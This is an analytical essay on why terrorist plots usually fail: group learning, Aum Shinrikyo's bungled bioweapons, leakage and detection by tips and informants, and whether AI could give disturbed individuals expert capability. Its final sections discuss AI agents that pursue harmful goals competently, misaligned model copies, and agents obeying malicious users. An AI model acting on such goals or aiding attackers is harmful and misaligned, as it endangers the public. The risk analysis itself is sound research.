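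*Aptitude for Destruction* (2005), a report by the American research organization RAND, breaks group learning into four processes: acquiring knowledge, interpreting it, distributing it among members and storing it. Secrecy most obviously interferes with distribution, and a group loses the knowledge stored in its members' heads when they are arrested or die. RAND argues that a group that can't learn depends largely on chance, because it has to hope that its members already have the right skills and that its usual methods will keep working. A lone actor is in much the same position, with only one person's skills to draw on.

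RAND, however, deliberately studied organizations that had been good at learning, and concluded that a group's ability to learn largely determines how dangerous it is. Kenney found little of this ability among the militants in Britain and Spain. Neither conclusion applies to all terrorists, but together they suggest that plotters struggle to learn because of the conditions they have to learn in. A group avoids much of this difficulty if it has a safe place to train and members who survive long enough to teach others.

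### Aum Shinrikyo's money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo is the best available test of whether most plotters fail only because they are poor and untrained. The cult began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the 1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, and offices in several other countries. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it should bring about the apocalypse. Aum spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the people in charge of the work included trained scientists and a medical doctor. Yet its repeated attempts to use biological weapons seem to have harmed nobody.

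Much of what researchers know about this program comes from a project led by Richard Danzig, a former U.S. Secretary of the Navy. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reports on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek's review of the findings, notes that apparently no one had previously questioned these people in detail about the biological program. Some were on death row, and all were recalling events from well over a decade before. Bleek worked on the early stages of the project, so the review isn't a fully independent check.

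Bleek mostly describes problems of management and experience. The program followed Asahara's whims, and its members had short attention spans and gave little thought to technical difficulties. The head of the biological work had pursued doctoral studies in a neighboring field but lacked the practical experience the work required. Money could pay for buildings and equipment, but it didn't supply that experience.

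Bleek thinks that if Aum had solved the first problem it faced, other problems would probably have stopped it. Outside help that removes one obstacle therefore makes little difference when several more remain.

In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) compares Aum with government programs and finds that the same intangible factors, such as how people work together and pass on knowledge, held back small and large programs. Secret programs suffered more because their members could talk to and learn from fewer people. Her later book of the same name (2015) concludes that such programs rarely achieve the results their sponsors expect, however much they spend.

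*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, describes some of these factors. One is whether managers rule by trust or by fear. In the Soviet program, political interference and rigid planning led people to focus on following the correct procedure, and some faked results. Eden points to similar trouble in the nuclear programs of Iraq and Libya, where frightened scientists and officials gave their dictators unrealistic accounts of progress. Another is that written instructions are incomplete. Scientists adjust a procedure as they use it and seldom write the changes down, so a newcomer often needs to learn from someone who has done the work.

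These obstacles make a program slower, more expensive and less reliable, but a determined state can overcome them, as the Soviet Union did when it produced biological weapons on a large scale despite its inefficiency. Aum also went on to kill people with chemical weapons, most notoriously on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its members had persisted through years of failure, which the account of motivation by Schuurman and colleagues would not lead us to expect of a typical lone actor. They had a leader whose authority didn't depend on results, and many of the inner circle had already taken part in serious crimes, which made it hard to leave.

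Aum was also a very strange organization, and it is only one case. Bleek attributes its failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a future group might be less inept. The case shows that money and scientific training aren't enough, but not how a better-run group would have done or whether a new technology could replace some of the missing experience. In a podcast for George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even AI doesn't remove the barrier, because new tools require new expertise. Researchers have since begun to test that claim in trials with novices.

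### Are most plotters simply incompetent?

In *The Terrorism Delusion* (2012), Mueller and Stewart reviewed 50 cases of Islamist extremism that had come to light since the September 11 attacks. With few exceptions, the studies of these cases described the plotters in terms such as "incompetent", "amateurish" and "muddled". American officials have often described a much more able enemy. A 2009 Department of Homeland Security report called terrorists relentless, patient and flexible, and credited them with learning from experience. Mueller and Stewart argue that this description fits very few of the people who have plotted against the United States.

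Some plotters prepare absurdly badly. Plotters in Los Angeles put a nonexistent military base on their list of targets, and the police found them after they left a cellphone behind at a robbery. Two men in Seattle bought a machine gun from an FBI operative but had to save up for the bullets. Plotters who are neither Islamist nor American make similar mistakes. Mueller and Stewart mention a Norwegian neo-Nazi who set out to bomb a synagogue but took a tram in the wrong direction and attacked a mosque instead.

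Only seven of the 50 cases involved someone who committed violence in the United States or tried to. Three of those seven people tried to set off bombs, two on airliners and one in Times Square. All three failed, although the Times Square bomber had trained in Pakistan. The other four injured or killed people with guns or a vehicle. By Mueller and Stewart's count, Islamist terrorists killed perhaps 16 people in the United States in the decade or so after September 11.

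Their sample exaggerates how inept plotters are, because by their own classification the authorities created or substantially assisted 24 of the 50 plots. People who accept a weapon from an undercover agent are probably more gullible than people who don't. Two brothers also set off bombs at the Boston Marathon in 2013, so the claim that no terrorist had managed to set off even a primitive bomb in the United States since 2001 is out of date.

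Mueller and Stewart also point out that the United States had 60 to 70 terrorist incidents a year in the 1970s, most of them bombings. This fits the high success rate of far-left plots in the American Terrorism Study. If small groups were once fairly good at carrying out attacks, then incompetence depends on who is plotting, whom they can learn from and how closely the authorities are watching, and isn't a permanent trait of people who turn to terrorism.

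Even if most plotters are incompetent, a few competent ones can do most of the harm. Of the roughly 16 deaths Mueller and Stewart count, 13 occurred in a single attack, by an army psychiatrist at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Schuurman and colleagues similarly describe most lone actors as careless and not very lethal, but the rare patient and careful ones as among the most dangerous. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, was one of them.

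Mueller and Stewart accept that a few of the plotters they studied could have done serious damage, though on a small scale. They regard the September 11 attacks as an aberration that succeeded largely through luck, and note that Islamist terrorism outside war zones kills 200 to 400 people a year worldwide, about as many as drown in bathtubs in the United States. This is a fair argument against panic, but the September 11 attacks killed about as many people as ten years of terrorism at that rate, so any estimate of long-run harm depends heavily on how often such attacks happen.

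A hypothetical example shows why the few competent plotters matter so much. Suppose a country has 1,000 plotters, of whom 990 are inept and kill 0.02 people each on average, while ten are competent and kill 20 each. The inept plotters cause about 20 deaths in total and the competent ones cause 200. Making every inept plotter twice as deadly would raise the total by 9 percent, while making ten of them competent would raise it by about 91 percent.

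## Why are most plots discovered?

Most people who plan violence alone make little effort to hide it. Only 26 percent of the 55 lone actors whom Schuurman and colleagues studied took measures to keep the plot secret, while 86 percent told others about their radical or extremist convictions. About 58 percent led someone to think they were involved in suspicious and possibly violent activity, and 26 percent disclosed specific intentions, such as a plan to kill a particular person.

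The secrecy figure is the least certain of these. The researchers couldn't tell whether another 18 percent had taken precautions, so the true share could be as high as 44 percent. For the other three figures, information was missing in only 7 percent of cases. Even so, people may remember an ordinary angry remark as a warning once they know the speaker attacked someone.

Leakage usually started long before the violence. Threats to an intended victim came about five months before the attack or arrest on average. Other kinds of leakage began years before, often earlier than any practical preparation. These times are approximate and may overstate how early the warnings came, because the researchers used the earliest likely date when a source gave only a range.

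Studies of other samples found similar patterns. RUSI (2016), a British defense and security think tank, found that lone actors in Europe had often announced their intent and were more visible than people sometimes assume, though only 34 percent showed a change in behavior. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* used non-public information about lone actors in the United Kingdom and found that the vast majority showed signs of a grievance, growing intent, planning and efforts to gain capability before their attack or arrest. So the pattern probably isn't just due to what journalists choose to report.

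However, leakage doesn't guarantee discovery. Since about 74 percent of these lone actors attacked, at least 60 percent of the sample must have told others about their convictions and attacked anyway. Nearly half came into contact with the authorities while planning or preparing, often over unrelated crimes, and 27 percent were already suspected of involvement in terrorism. A warning stops a plot only if someone recognizes and reports it and the authorities find enough evidence to act.

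### Why plotters give themselves away

Some plotters want to be famous, which makes it hard for them to keep their plans secret. In April 2024 the authorities arrested a Maryland teenager who had written a document about carrying out two school shootings and setting a record for the number of people killed. The teenager had told a fellow hospital patient about the document, and the patient went to the police.

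*Fame-Seeking, Fixation, and Leakage* (Hagy, 2026) tested whether this case is typical, using data on 319 people responsible for non-Islamist terrorist attacks in the United States between 2001 and 2020. Attackers who sought fame were about three times as likely as others to leak explicitly, for example by making a threat or posting about the attack. Those with an obsessive interest in mass violence were about seven times as likely.

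These ratios probably overstate how much warning fame-seekers give. Hagy counts social media use during an attack as leakage, so someone who said nothing beforehand but livestreamed the violence would count as having leaked. The analysis also replaced missing values with the most common one. The database contains only people who got as far as an attack, so it can't show how often a wish for fame leads to discovery.

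Other plotters look for approval. Hearing others call violence justified can weaken a person's moral resistance to killing. Schuurman and colleagues found that 78 percent of the lone actors they studied had found encouragement or justification for violence in ideological material or the example of earlier attackers, and 33 percent had socialized with leaders or authority figures in radical or terrorist circles. A plotter who asks a respected figure whether an attack would be legitimate reveals that they are considering one.

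Plotters also need practical help. Even in this sample of lone actors, 16 percent received help with planning and 29 percent with preparation, sometimes from people who didn't know what the help was for. Most of the actors prepared at home or nearby, often for months, so relatives, housemates and neighbors had many chances to notice something.

Schuurman and colleagues attribute plotters' lapses to inexperience, carelessness and a desire for infamy. They reject the explanation that plotters who expect to die in the attack have no reason to be careful, because an arrest beforehand would ruin the plan whether or not the plotter hoped to survive it. Inexperience and carelessness fit the poor planning of many plotters, but a desire for infamy gives even a skilled person a reason to talk.

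### How the police find out

PIRUS-Plots records how law enforcement first became aware of each foiled plot. Jensen and colleagues give these shares for plots intended to cause mass casualties:

| First source of information | Share of foiled mass-casualty plots |
|---|---|
| Tip from the community | 33.0% |
| Informant or undercover officer | 24.8% |
| Separate criminal investigation | 13.7% |
| Social media | 9.9% |
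| Tip from family or friends | 9.6% |
| Someone in the group | 4.3% |
| Surveillance | 1.9% |
| Tip from a bank | 0.2% |

The authorities learned of nearly half of these plots because somebody chose to tell them. Surveillance may have helped once investigators had a suspect to watch, but it was rarely how they first heard of a plot.

Family and friends supplied less than a third as many first tips as the wider community, although they are in the best position to notice a change in someone. Jensen and colleagues cite research that reluctance to report is strongest among people close to the plotter. Strangers who see a threat online have no relationship with the plotter to protect. Recorded threats before an attack or arrest became more common in 2011–2021 than in the previous decade. The researchers attribute this partly to social media and partly to wider use of informants. Plotters may therefore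 not have become much more talkative, because more of the people listening to them may have been working with the police.

Informants often enter a case after something else has alerted the authorities. Informants or undercover officers helped to foil 316 plots, but they were the first source of information in about 150 of them, by a rough calculation from the figures for each type of plot. Where the authorities place informants also affects which plots they discover. About 42 percent of the 316 plots had a jihadist connection, while less than a quarter involved anti-government or white supremacist plotters. Critics argue that the use of informants unfairly targets ethnic and religious minorities, and Jensen and colleagues say the data lend some support to that charge.

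Discovery nearly always ends a plot. In the statistical models of violent plots, the odds that attackers used a weapon were 93 percent lower when there was an informant, 92 percent lower when a bystander gave a tip, and 79 percent lower when a plotter had expressed a threat. Neither the size of the local police force nor the distance to the nearest FBI field office made a statistically significant difference.

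The figures for informants and tips partly reflect the fact that authorities who know about a plot will usually try to stop it before anyone gets hurt. They are weak evidence of how many more plots the police would uncover by recruiting more informants. But they suggest that specific information matters more than having many officers nearby.

Too much information can also be a problem, because far more people make violent remarks than plan violence. *Killing All Infidels* (Bondü, 2025) compared leakage by Islamist attackers in Germany with similar statements from a comparison group and found significant differences in their content and characteristics. The results became the basis of a risk assessment tool. *Seeing Through Troubled Water* (2025), a review of that tool and another based on behavioral warning signs, concludes that both seem able to identify people planning terrorist violence,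 but that both need further validation. Even a fairly accurate tool would raise many false alarms if only a tiny fraction of the people it assessed were plotters.

### Ordinary tips or clever analysis?

After the September 11 attacks, many people concluded that American agencies had the necessary information but failed to "connect the dots". The White House reached a similar conclusion after a man tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. If that is the usual problem, the best remedy is to better analyze the information agencies already have.

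In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) argues that this view is wrong for most plots. The study covers 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets, at home and abroad, between 1987 and October 2010. Fifteen failed during the attempt, the plotters called off nine, and there was too little reliable information to explain why 24 failed. The authorities or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128 before the plotters could attempt an attack.

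Of these 128 plots, 89 were domestic. Human sources (informants, undercover agents or tips from the public) helped stop 66 of those 89. Intercepted communications helped in 11, and chance encounters with police or other officials in 8. A plot could belong to more than one category. Dahl concludes that plots usually fail because investigators get precise information about what particular people are planning, and seldom because an analyst pieces together faint clues.

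A store clerk exposed a plot to attack the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey. In January 2006 the plotters took a videotape of their training to an electronics store to have it copied to DVD. The clerk saw men firing what looked like automatic rifles, and wasn't sure whether it was serious. After talking to his family that night, he told his managers and called the police. The FBI then placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months before making arrests. A court convicted five of the men of conspiring to kill military personnel. Noticing that the tape was suspicious took no unusual insight, but the case depended on the clerk's decision to report it.

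Secrecy makes the comparison less certain. The data come from public sources, and a tip or an informant's evidence is more likely to come out in court than the details of an interception. Human sources also played a smaller part overseas, where they helped stop 14 of 39 plots, while intelligence or security operations abroad helped stop 22. Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, was living in the United States but had trained with al-Qaeda in Pakistan. American authorities apparently learned of him through foreign intelligence, including emails that British officials had intercepted.

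There is also a selection problem, which Dahl acknowledges. All 176 cases failed, so the study can't show whether the police had equally good tips or informants in plots that succeeded. It also can't rule out that better analysis would have prevented some successful attacks, because it excludes any plot that succeeded because nobody connected the clues in time.

Still, PIRUS-Plots, which a different research team compiled using different definitions, shows a similar pattern in domestic plots over a longer period. The authorities therefore probably learn of most of the plots they stop through other people. It doesn't follow that tips and informants would be enough to stop the rest.

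### Secrecy costs capability

A group has more skills than a lone actor, but its members have to communicate, which can expose them. *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), by the political scientist Jacob Shapiro, examines how terrorist groups deal with this problem. According to a review by Marone (2014), the book identifies two trade-offs. Leaders have to accept less security to make sure that members spend money properly, and also to control what members attack.

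Leaders need this control because their followers don't always want the same things. In *The Business Habits of Highly Effective Terrorists* (2013), Shapiro explains that too much violence can damage a group's cause as much as too little. Groups also recruit people drawn to violence, who are often bad at following orders. Large attacks need a lot of coordination as well. To manage all this, groups keep a surprising amount of paperwork. Al-Qaeda in Iraq kept spreadsheets of salary payments to hundreds of fighters, and al-Qaeda's military commander once complained that an explosives expert hadn't handed in his travel receipts. Intelligence agencies can use such records, along with calls and emails, to find out what a group is doing.

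*Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2012) looked for the same pattern in 90 memoirs by people who had taken part in terrorist groups since 1880. Fifty-seven described substantial problems caused by members' differing preferences, and 25 mentioned monitoring that made the group less secure. Terrorists who write memoirs aren't typical, but they have little reason to exaggerate their record-keeping, so the true share may be higher.

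A mathematical model in the same paper explains why groups accept the risk. When an operation fails, the leader often can't tell whether the operative was lazy or unlucky. Replacements are also scarce, because few people are willing to join and recruiting them is risky. Threatening to drop bad operatives motivates people only if the leader can remember who did what over several operations. Since leaders may die or go to prison, the group needs a record that outlasts them, usually a written one.

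The trade-off may be less rigid than this suggests. The Provisional IRA, an Irish republican group, reorganized itself in the late 1970s and became more secure and efficient without losing much control. Shapiro treats such improvements as rare, but Marone questions this and asks for a fuller explanation of how the group did it.

Lone actors avoid most of these problems because they have no subordinates to supervise and send fewer messages that can be intercepted. CNA reports that the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security also point to lone actors' ability to radicalize independently and get weapons easily. But lone actors do less to prepare. Schuurman and colleagues cite research on 476 American incidents in which groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors. The additional acts gave the police more to notice, but they also reflect how much more work a group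 can do.

The models by Jensen and colleagues contain evidence for both sides of the trade-off between secrecy and skill. Each additional connection to another extremist raised the odds of an attack by 26 percent, perhaps because connected plotters could learn from others. Attempts to recruit people for the plot lowered the odds by 82 percent. Acting alone made no significant difference in these models. The gain in secrecy may have roughly offset the loss of skill, or both effects may have been small.

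A simple hypothetical calculation shows how the balance can change. Suppose that each participant independently has a probability *q* of exposing the plot, and that an undetected attack works with probability *s*. With *n* participants:

P(success) = (1 − q)ⁿ × s

Suppose *s* is 60 percent for a group of eight and 30 percent for a lone actor. If *q* is 5 percent, the group succeeds 40 percent of the time and the lone actor 29 percent. If better policing raises *q* to 15 percent, the group's chance drops to 16 percent, while the lone actor's drops only to 26 percent. This could be one reason organized far-left groups once succeeded fairly often while later al-Qaeda-inspired plots mostly failed. It would also mean that effective policing leaves behind attackers who are harder to find but less capable.

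Many lone actors, however, never consciously weigh skill against secrecy. *Radicalization patterns and modes of attack planning and preparation among lone-actor terrorists* (Lindekilde, O'Connor and Schuurman, 2017) describes people who stay in touch with radical circles but don't fit in. Some lack the confidence to put themselves forward, and others are rejected because they are domineering or seem erratic and unreliable to their peers. People who end up alone for these reasons lose a group's help without necessarily becoming more discreet, which may be why so many lone actors are both unskilled and easy to notice.

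### The few who keep quiet

Anders Breivik was one of the rare lone actors who avoided leakage and were very dangerous. Another was Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign. Schuurman and colleagues argue that the popular image of the "lone wolf" comes from such exceptions rather than the majority of cases.

About 14 of the 55 lone actors took some precautions, but it seems to be rare for anyone to combine precautions with patience, skill and a willingness to tell nobody. The same self-control might help a person both stay hidden and carry out a difficult plan. Secrecy and lethality would then tend to go together even if secrecy didn't make attacks deadlier.

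Detection also raises the share of secretive people among the plotters who go on to attack. Suppose 90 of 100 plotters leak their plans, and the authorities stop 70 percent of them and 20 percent of the other ten. That leaves 27 who leaked and eight who didn't, so secretive people make up 10 percent of the plotters but 23 percent of the attackers. If they are also more capable, their share of the deaths will be higher still.

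We can't estimate how large these effects are from Kaczynski and Breivik alone. We know about them because their attacks succeeded, whereas a secretive person who gave up or built something that didn't work might leave no record. The average secretive plotter could therefore be much less dangerous than these two. But the authorities mostly find plots through what other people see and hear, and this works least well against someone who gives witnesses nothing to report.

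## Are people with extreme intent less capable than others?

Ted Kaczynski was a mathematician, and Anders Breivik was unusually patient and careful. People who combine such abilities with a wish to kill are very rare. One reason could be that people who want to do enormous harm tend to lack the ability to do it. If so, this would give society a protection that nobody planned, and a technology that spread ability widely would weaken it.

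The worry is older than today's AI. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, while biological and chemical weapons programs had tended to need large-scale activities. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and warned of "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

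Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that large-scale destruction requires both motive and ability, and that the two may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to cause a biological catastrophe today is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career, and so is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of people for no benefit. A powerful AI system could "break the correlation" by giving an expert's ability to a disturbed loner who has only the motive. Some extremism researchers, such as Klempner (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, make the simpler argument that a lack of capability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motivation has.

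Few people have both extreme intent and the ability to act on it, for at least three possible reasons. Capable people may have too much to lose, the traits behind extreme intent may also get in the way of long projects, or extreme intent may be so rare that hardly anyone would have both by chance. AI help would get around some of these obstacles more easily than others.

### Chance and small numbers

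Chance needs the fewest assumptions. The number of people who have both the motive and the ability for mass killing is

Expected number = population × P(motive) × P(ability given motive)

Suppose a country has 100 million adults, of whom one in a million wants to kill on a vast scale and one in 1,000 would be able to. Then 100 people have the motive. If motive and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1. If people with the motive are a tenth as likely as others to be capable, it is 0.01. Either way, the country most likely has nobody with both, so we can't infer from an absence of attacks whether people with the motive are less capable than others.

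Amodei's warning doesn't depend on a negative relation between motive and ability either. If AI gave the ability to one in ten of the people with the motive, the expected number of people with both would rise to ten, with or without that relation. A negative relation would make the increase larger, because fewer people would have had both to begin with, but the danger afterwards would be the same.

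A negative correlation between extreme intent and capability in individuals also offers less protection against groups, because a group can combine one person's motive with another's training. Amodei mentions Aum Shinrikyo as an exception to this pattern but mistakenly calls Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology, its leader. Shoko Asahara led the cult and relied on followers with scientific training.

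### Careers and colleagues

A person usually needs years of study and work to become an expert, and by then has a salary, a reputation and perhaps a family to lose. Experts also spend those years among teachers and colleagues who might notice that something is wrong, and the authorities discover most plots through what other people notice.

This protection sometimes fails. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher for the U.S. government, was solely responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had a career and colleagues. One case among all the people who have worked in the field doesn't refute the explanation, but it means that a good job doesn't always prevent someone from carrying out an attack.

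*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a more serious challenge. It estimates how often different kinds of people would try to cause an epidemic deliberately. Several of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that trained biologists might be more likely to try than other people, because they are more aware that the option exists and because a person who expects to succeed has more reason to make the effort. Righetti estimates about 0.3 attempts per million people per year for biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 0.03 for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 0.01 for everyone else. On these figures, the most capable people are 30 times as likely to try as the least capable.

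Judgments on this question concern events that have hardly ever happened, and their uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Public records contain only 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of these people seem to have had a degree in science or engineering. That share is well above the general population's, but 13 cases are too few to settle much, and records of failed attempts are incomplete.

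Amodei and Righetti may also disagree less than it seems, because Amodei means the wish to kill, whereas Righetti means the chance that someone makes a serious attempt, which also depends on whether the plan looks feasible. Experts could be less likely than others to want mass death but more likely to act if they do. This fits the view of Schuurman and colleagues that intent and capability reinforce each other. In a scenario where AI systems can coach people through the work, Righetti doubles the estimated rate of attempts for everyone except the trained biologists.

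### Why are there so many engineers among Islamist extremists?

In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) found that terrorists in much of the Muslim world were more educated than their neighbors, which we would not expect if education protected people against extremism. They looked for information on the education of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world and 265 citizens or residents of Western countries who had plotted or carried out attacks in the West.

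| | Muslim world | Western countries |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 404 | 265 |
| People whose education is known | 284 | 54 |
| Some higher education, as a share of those known | 69% | 61% |
| Some higher education, as a share of the whole sample | 48.5% | 12.5% |
| Engineers, as a share of those whose subject is known | 44% | 59% |

In the Arab world of the 1980s, only about 12 percent of young people went on to higher education. Members of these groups were about four times as likely to have done so, even assuming that every militant whose education is unknown did not. About 18 percent of male students studied engineering in the countries with suitable data, but the odds that an educated militant had studied it were about three and a half times what one would expect from that share.

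The Western sample is weaker evidence. Gambetta and Hertog suspect that most of the people in it whose education is unknown had no higher education, since journalists would probably have mentioned a degree. If so, Western plotters were less educated than militants elsewhere. The share of engineers in that sample is based on only 22 people.

Amodei answers that such findings reflect selection. If an attack takes a lot of ability, the people who succeed will be capable, even if most of those with the motive are not. This explanation fits well with a study that Peter Bergen describes in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at the U.S. Military Academy. The study covered 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, including September 11. All the masterminds had university degrees, and more than half of the attackers had attended university. But these were among the most successful terrorist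 attacks of their time, so their planners are a poor guide to everyone who wanted to do something similar.

Selection by success explains less of Gambetta and Hertog's result, because most of their sample came from lists of group members, not successful attackers. Recruitment could still have skewed the sample toward educated people. Under al-Qaeda's early rules, members were ideally supposed to have a college degree, and a jihadist training manual listed patience, discipline and intelligence as qualities to look for in recruits. Less educated members in junior roles may also be missing from the records. We therefore can't use the data to estimate how common extreme intent is among educated people in general.

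A degree is an imperfect measure of the ability to carry out an attack, as the failed car bombings by doctors in Britain showed. Gambetta and Hertog rejected the idea that extremist groups wanted engineers for their technical skills. They found no evidence that groups chose recruits that way, and personal trust seemed to matter more. Many of Hamas's engineers had management jobs with no technical function. Groups with many engineers also did not seem more destructive than groups such as the Provisional IRA, whose members mostly had little education.

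Their explanation combines personality with disappointment. Engineering may attract people who like order and clear answers. In an American survey of male academics, the odds of being both religious and conservative were about seven times as high for engineers as for social scientists. In many Muslim countries, ambitious students took prestigious engineering degrees and then couldn't find jobs to match. Saudi Arabia is an exception that supports this part of the theory. Engineers there can easily find good jobs, and only 2 of the 20 Saudi militants in their data with a known subject of study were engineers, as Good Authority's *This is the group that's surprisingly prone to violent extremism* explains.

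The study counts against the idea that education alone keeps people from violence, and it gives some evidence that a good career does. A degree without the expected job may be worse than no degree, because it leaves a capable person with a grievance. But the sample was only twenty Saudis, and some who studied other subjects became militants too.

Among specialists, Amodei worries most about biologists rather than engineers. Graduates in medicine and science were not over-represented in the violent Middle Eastern groups, although they were over-represented in non-violent Islamist movements. Gambetta and Hertog also call the share of engineers who became militants minuscule.

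### Can unstable people finish long projects?

Another possibility is that the traits that make someone want to kill also make it hard to carry out a plan. There is good evidence of a similar link for ordinary violence. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, linked the military test scores of 700,514 Swedish men to their criminal records. Brothers in the study who had been convicted of a violent crime averaged 3.8 on a nine-point scale of cognitive ability, compared with 5.2 for those who had not.

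Family background accounts for some of this gap. The association between ability and convictions shrank by nearly half in comparisons between full brothers, though part of that drop was probably due to imperfect measurement. The remaining association could mean that low ability contributes to violence, or that a third factor, such as poor self-control, affects both.

Findings about Swedish assault convictions may not apply to terrorism, however. More than 6 percent of the full brothers had a conviction for violence, and much of that violence was presumably impulsive. Terrorism is much rarer and usually takes at least some planning. *The Base Rate Study* (2020) reports that studies of terrorists' education have produced mixed results. One found that 54 jihadist terrorists in the United Kingdom were more educated than the general population. Another found that terrorists were less educated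 and less likely to have a job than nonviolent people with extreme beliefs. Both could be true if extreme beliefs appeal to educated people but the believers who turn to violence tend to be the less successful ones.

Organized groups can also screen out unstable people, as al-Qaeda tried to do. The September 11 hijackers followed a demanding plan for a long time. If people with extreme intent tend to have poor self-control, this is probably true mainly of those who act alone, many of whom do so because groups found them erratic.

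This explanation matters for AI because good advice doesn't make people patient. Amodei considers the explanation part of the best objection to the argument. A project that takes months may be too much for most disturbed people even if an AI system guides them through every step, and biological weapons may not suit the military fantasies that many violent people have. Amodei still calls this "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and a few terrorists are willing to put in the time. An agent that did the work itself would also require much less patience from its user.

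### How many people want unlimited killing?

Few terrorists want to kill as many people as possible. Most want attention or political change, and too much violence can lose them support. Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists away from weapons that could spread from person to person, perhaps because these could also kill their own side. The threshold for "mass casualties" in PIRUS-Plots was also low, at four or more people.

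The number of easy attacks gives a rough idea of how rare the motive is. In 2016 a man with no training from a terrorist group shot and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, about ten times as many as Ivins killed with a leading expert's knowledge. Vehicle attacks take even less skill. Bergen uses such cases to explain why terrorists stay with simple methods, but the cases also bear on Klempner's claim that capability is the main constraint. If millions of people wanted to commit mass murder and lacked only the skill for a more ambitious attack, we would expect many more simple attacks. Capability may well limit how many people the worst attacks kill, while the total number of attacks stays low because few people want to commit one.

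Still, a very small group could be enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it themselves. Their reasons might include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. He argues that a large enough population will include someone willing to take almost any given action, however self-defeating, and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

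Bostrom presents no data for this figure, but it isn't obviously absurd. Righetti's lowest rate, 0.01 attempts per million people per year, would add up to 0.6 people per million over 60 years of adult life if each attempt came from a different person. The two figures measure slightly different things, and both depend heavily on judgment, so their agreement is only weak support for Bostrom's.

One might hope to make the group smaller. Ćirković, replying to Bostrom, proposes doing so through deradicalization. Bostrom expects little from this approach because nobody knows how many willing people a catastrophe would require. Suppose that the number needed is somewhere between 1 and 1,000, that each tenfold range is equally likely, and that 1,000 such people exist. A catastrophe is then certain in this simple model. Halving the group to 500 lowers the probability only to

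log₁₀(500) / log₁₀(1,000) ≈ 0.90

Halving the group lowers the risk by 10 percent. If the range instead runs from one to a million people, and the group starts at a million, halving it lowers the risk by 5 percent. Both figures depend on the assumption that a technology might allow a single person to cause the catastrophe. Bostrom accepts that if the technology still required rare expertise at first, screening the few people who had it could help much more.

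The size of the group isn't fixed either. Amodei points out that serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and that mass shootings later became more common, with no new technology to explain the change. Killers seem to have copied one another. Righetti mentions a similar rise in jihadist attacks in the West, from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. A method that attracts nobody today could attract people after one well-publicized attack.

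### What would carry over to an AI agent?

The checks that a long career places on people wouldn't apply to an AI agent. It gets its abilities from training, so it can become highly skilled without spending ten years among colleagues or building a life it would hate to lose. Developers do examine their systems, but they have to build and maintain that safeguard, whereas a medical student's classmates notice odd behavior without anyone planning it. An agent might avoid a risky action because failure would keep it from reaching its goal, but this caution wouldn't make it benign.

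There is also little reason to expect a harmful goal to make an agent disorganized. The game-playing agent that had learned the wrong goal still got through the level skillfully. One simple game is weak evidence about more advanced systems, and human patterns could partly carry over. Amodei mentions a hypothesis that AI models learn to simulate characters from human writing and that later training selects one of them. If so, a model's goals might be connected with the rest of its character, much as they are in people. But that connection wouldn't necessarily make harmful models less capable, since human writing includes many highly competent villains.

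So few people want mass death that they are unlikely to include an expert. Copies of an AI model, however, all have roughly the same abilities, so if training gave a capable model a harmful goal, every copy could have both the goal and the skill to pursue it. For the same reason, making a million copies of a well-behaved model doesn't create a million separate chances of getting a bad one, as adding a million people would. The number of differently trained models may therefore matter more than the number of agents in use, although instructions and circumstances can make copies of the same model behave differently.

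If an agent obeys a malicious user, it no longer matters whether motive and ability are related in people. Protection then depends on the agent refusing or someone stopping it.

So these explanations don't ensure that a capable agent will have benign goals, but that doesn't make harmful goals likely. Developers can try to shape an agent's goals directly, which universities can't do with their biology students. Amodei is optimistic that such training, combined with research into how models work internally and outside rules, can deal with the danger. Bostrom's estimate doesn't help us judge the odds, because it assumes a recognizably human range of motives. Even if one person in a million would destroy civilization given the chance, the share of training runs that produce an agent with a comparable goal could be far higher or practically zero.

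## How much has AI helped human attackers so far?

Some attackers and plotters now use AI chatbots to research, plan or justify violence, but there is little evidence so far that this has made their attacks more successful. Kempkey and colleagues reach this conclusion and cite several American cases of such use from 2025, including a truck attack in New Orleans and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from July 2026, predicts a modest increase in low-level attackers' competence rather than a wave of sophisticated attacks.

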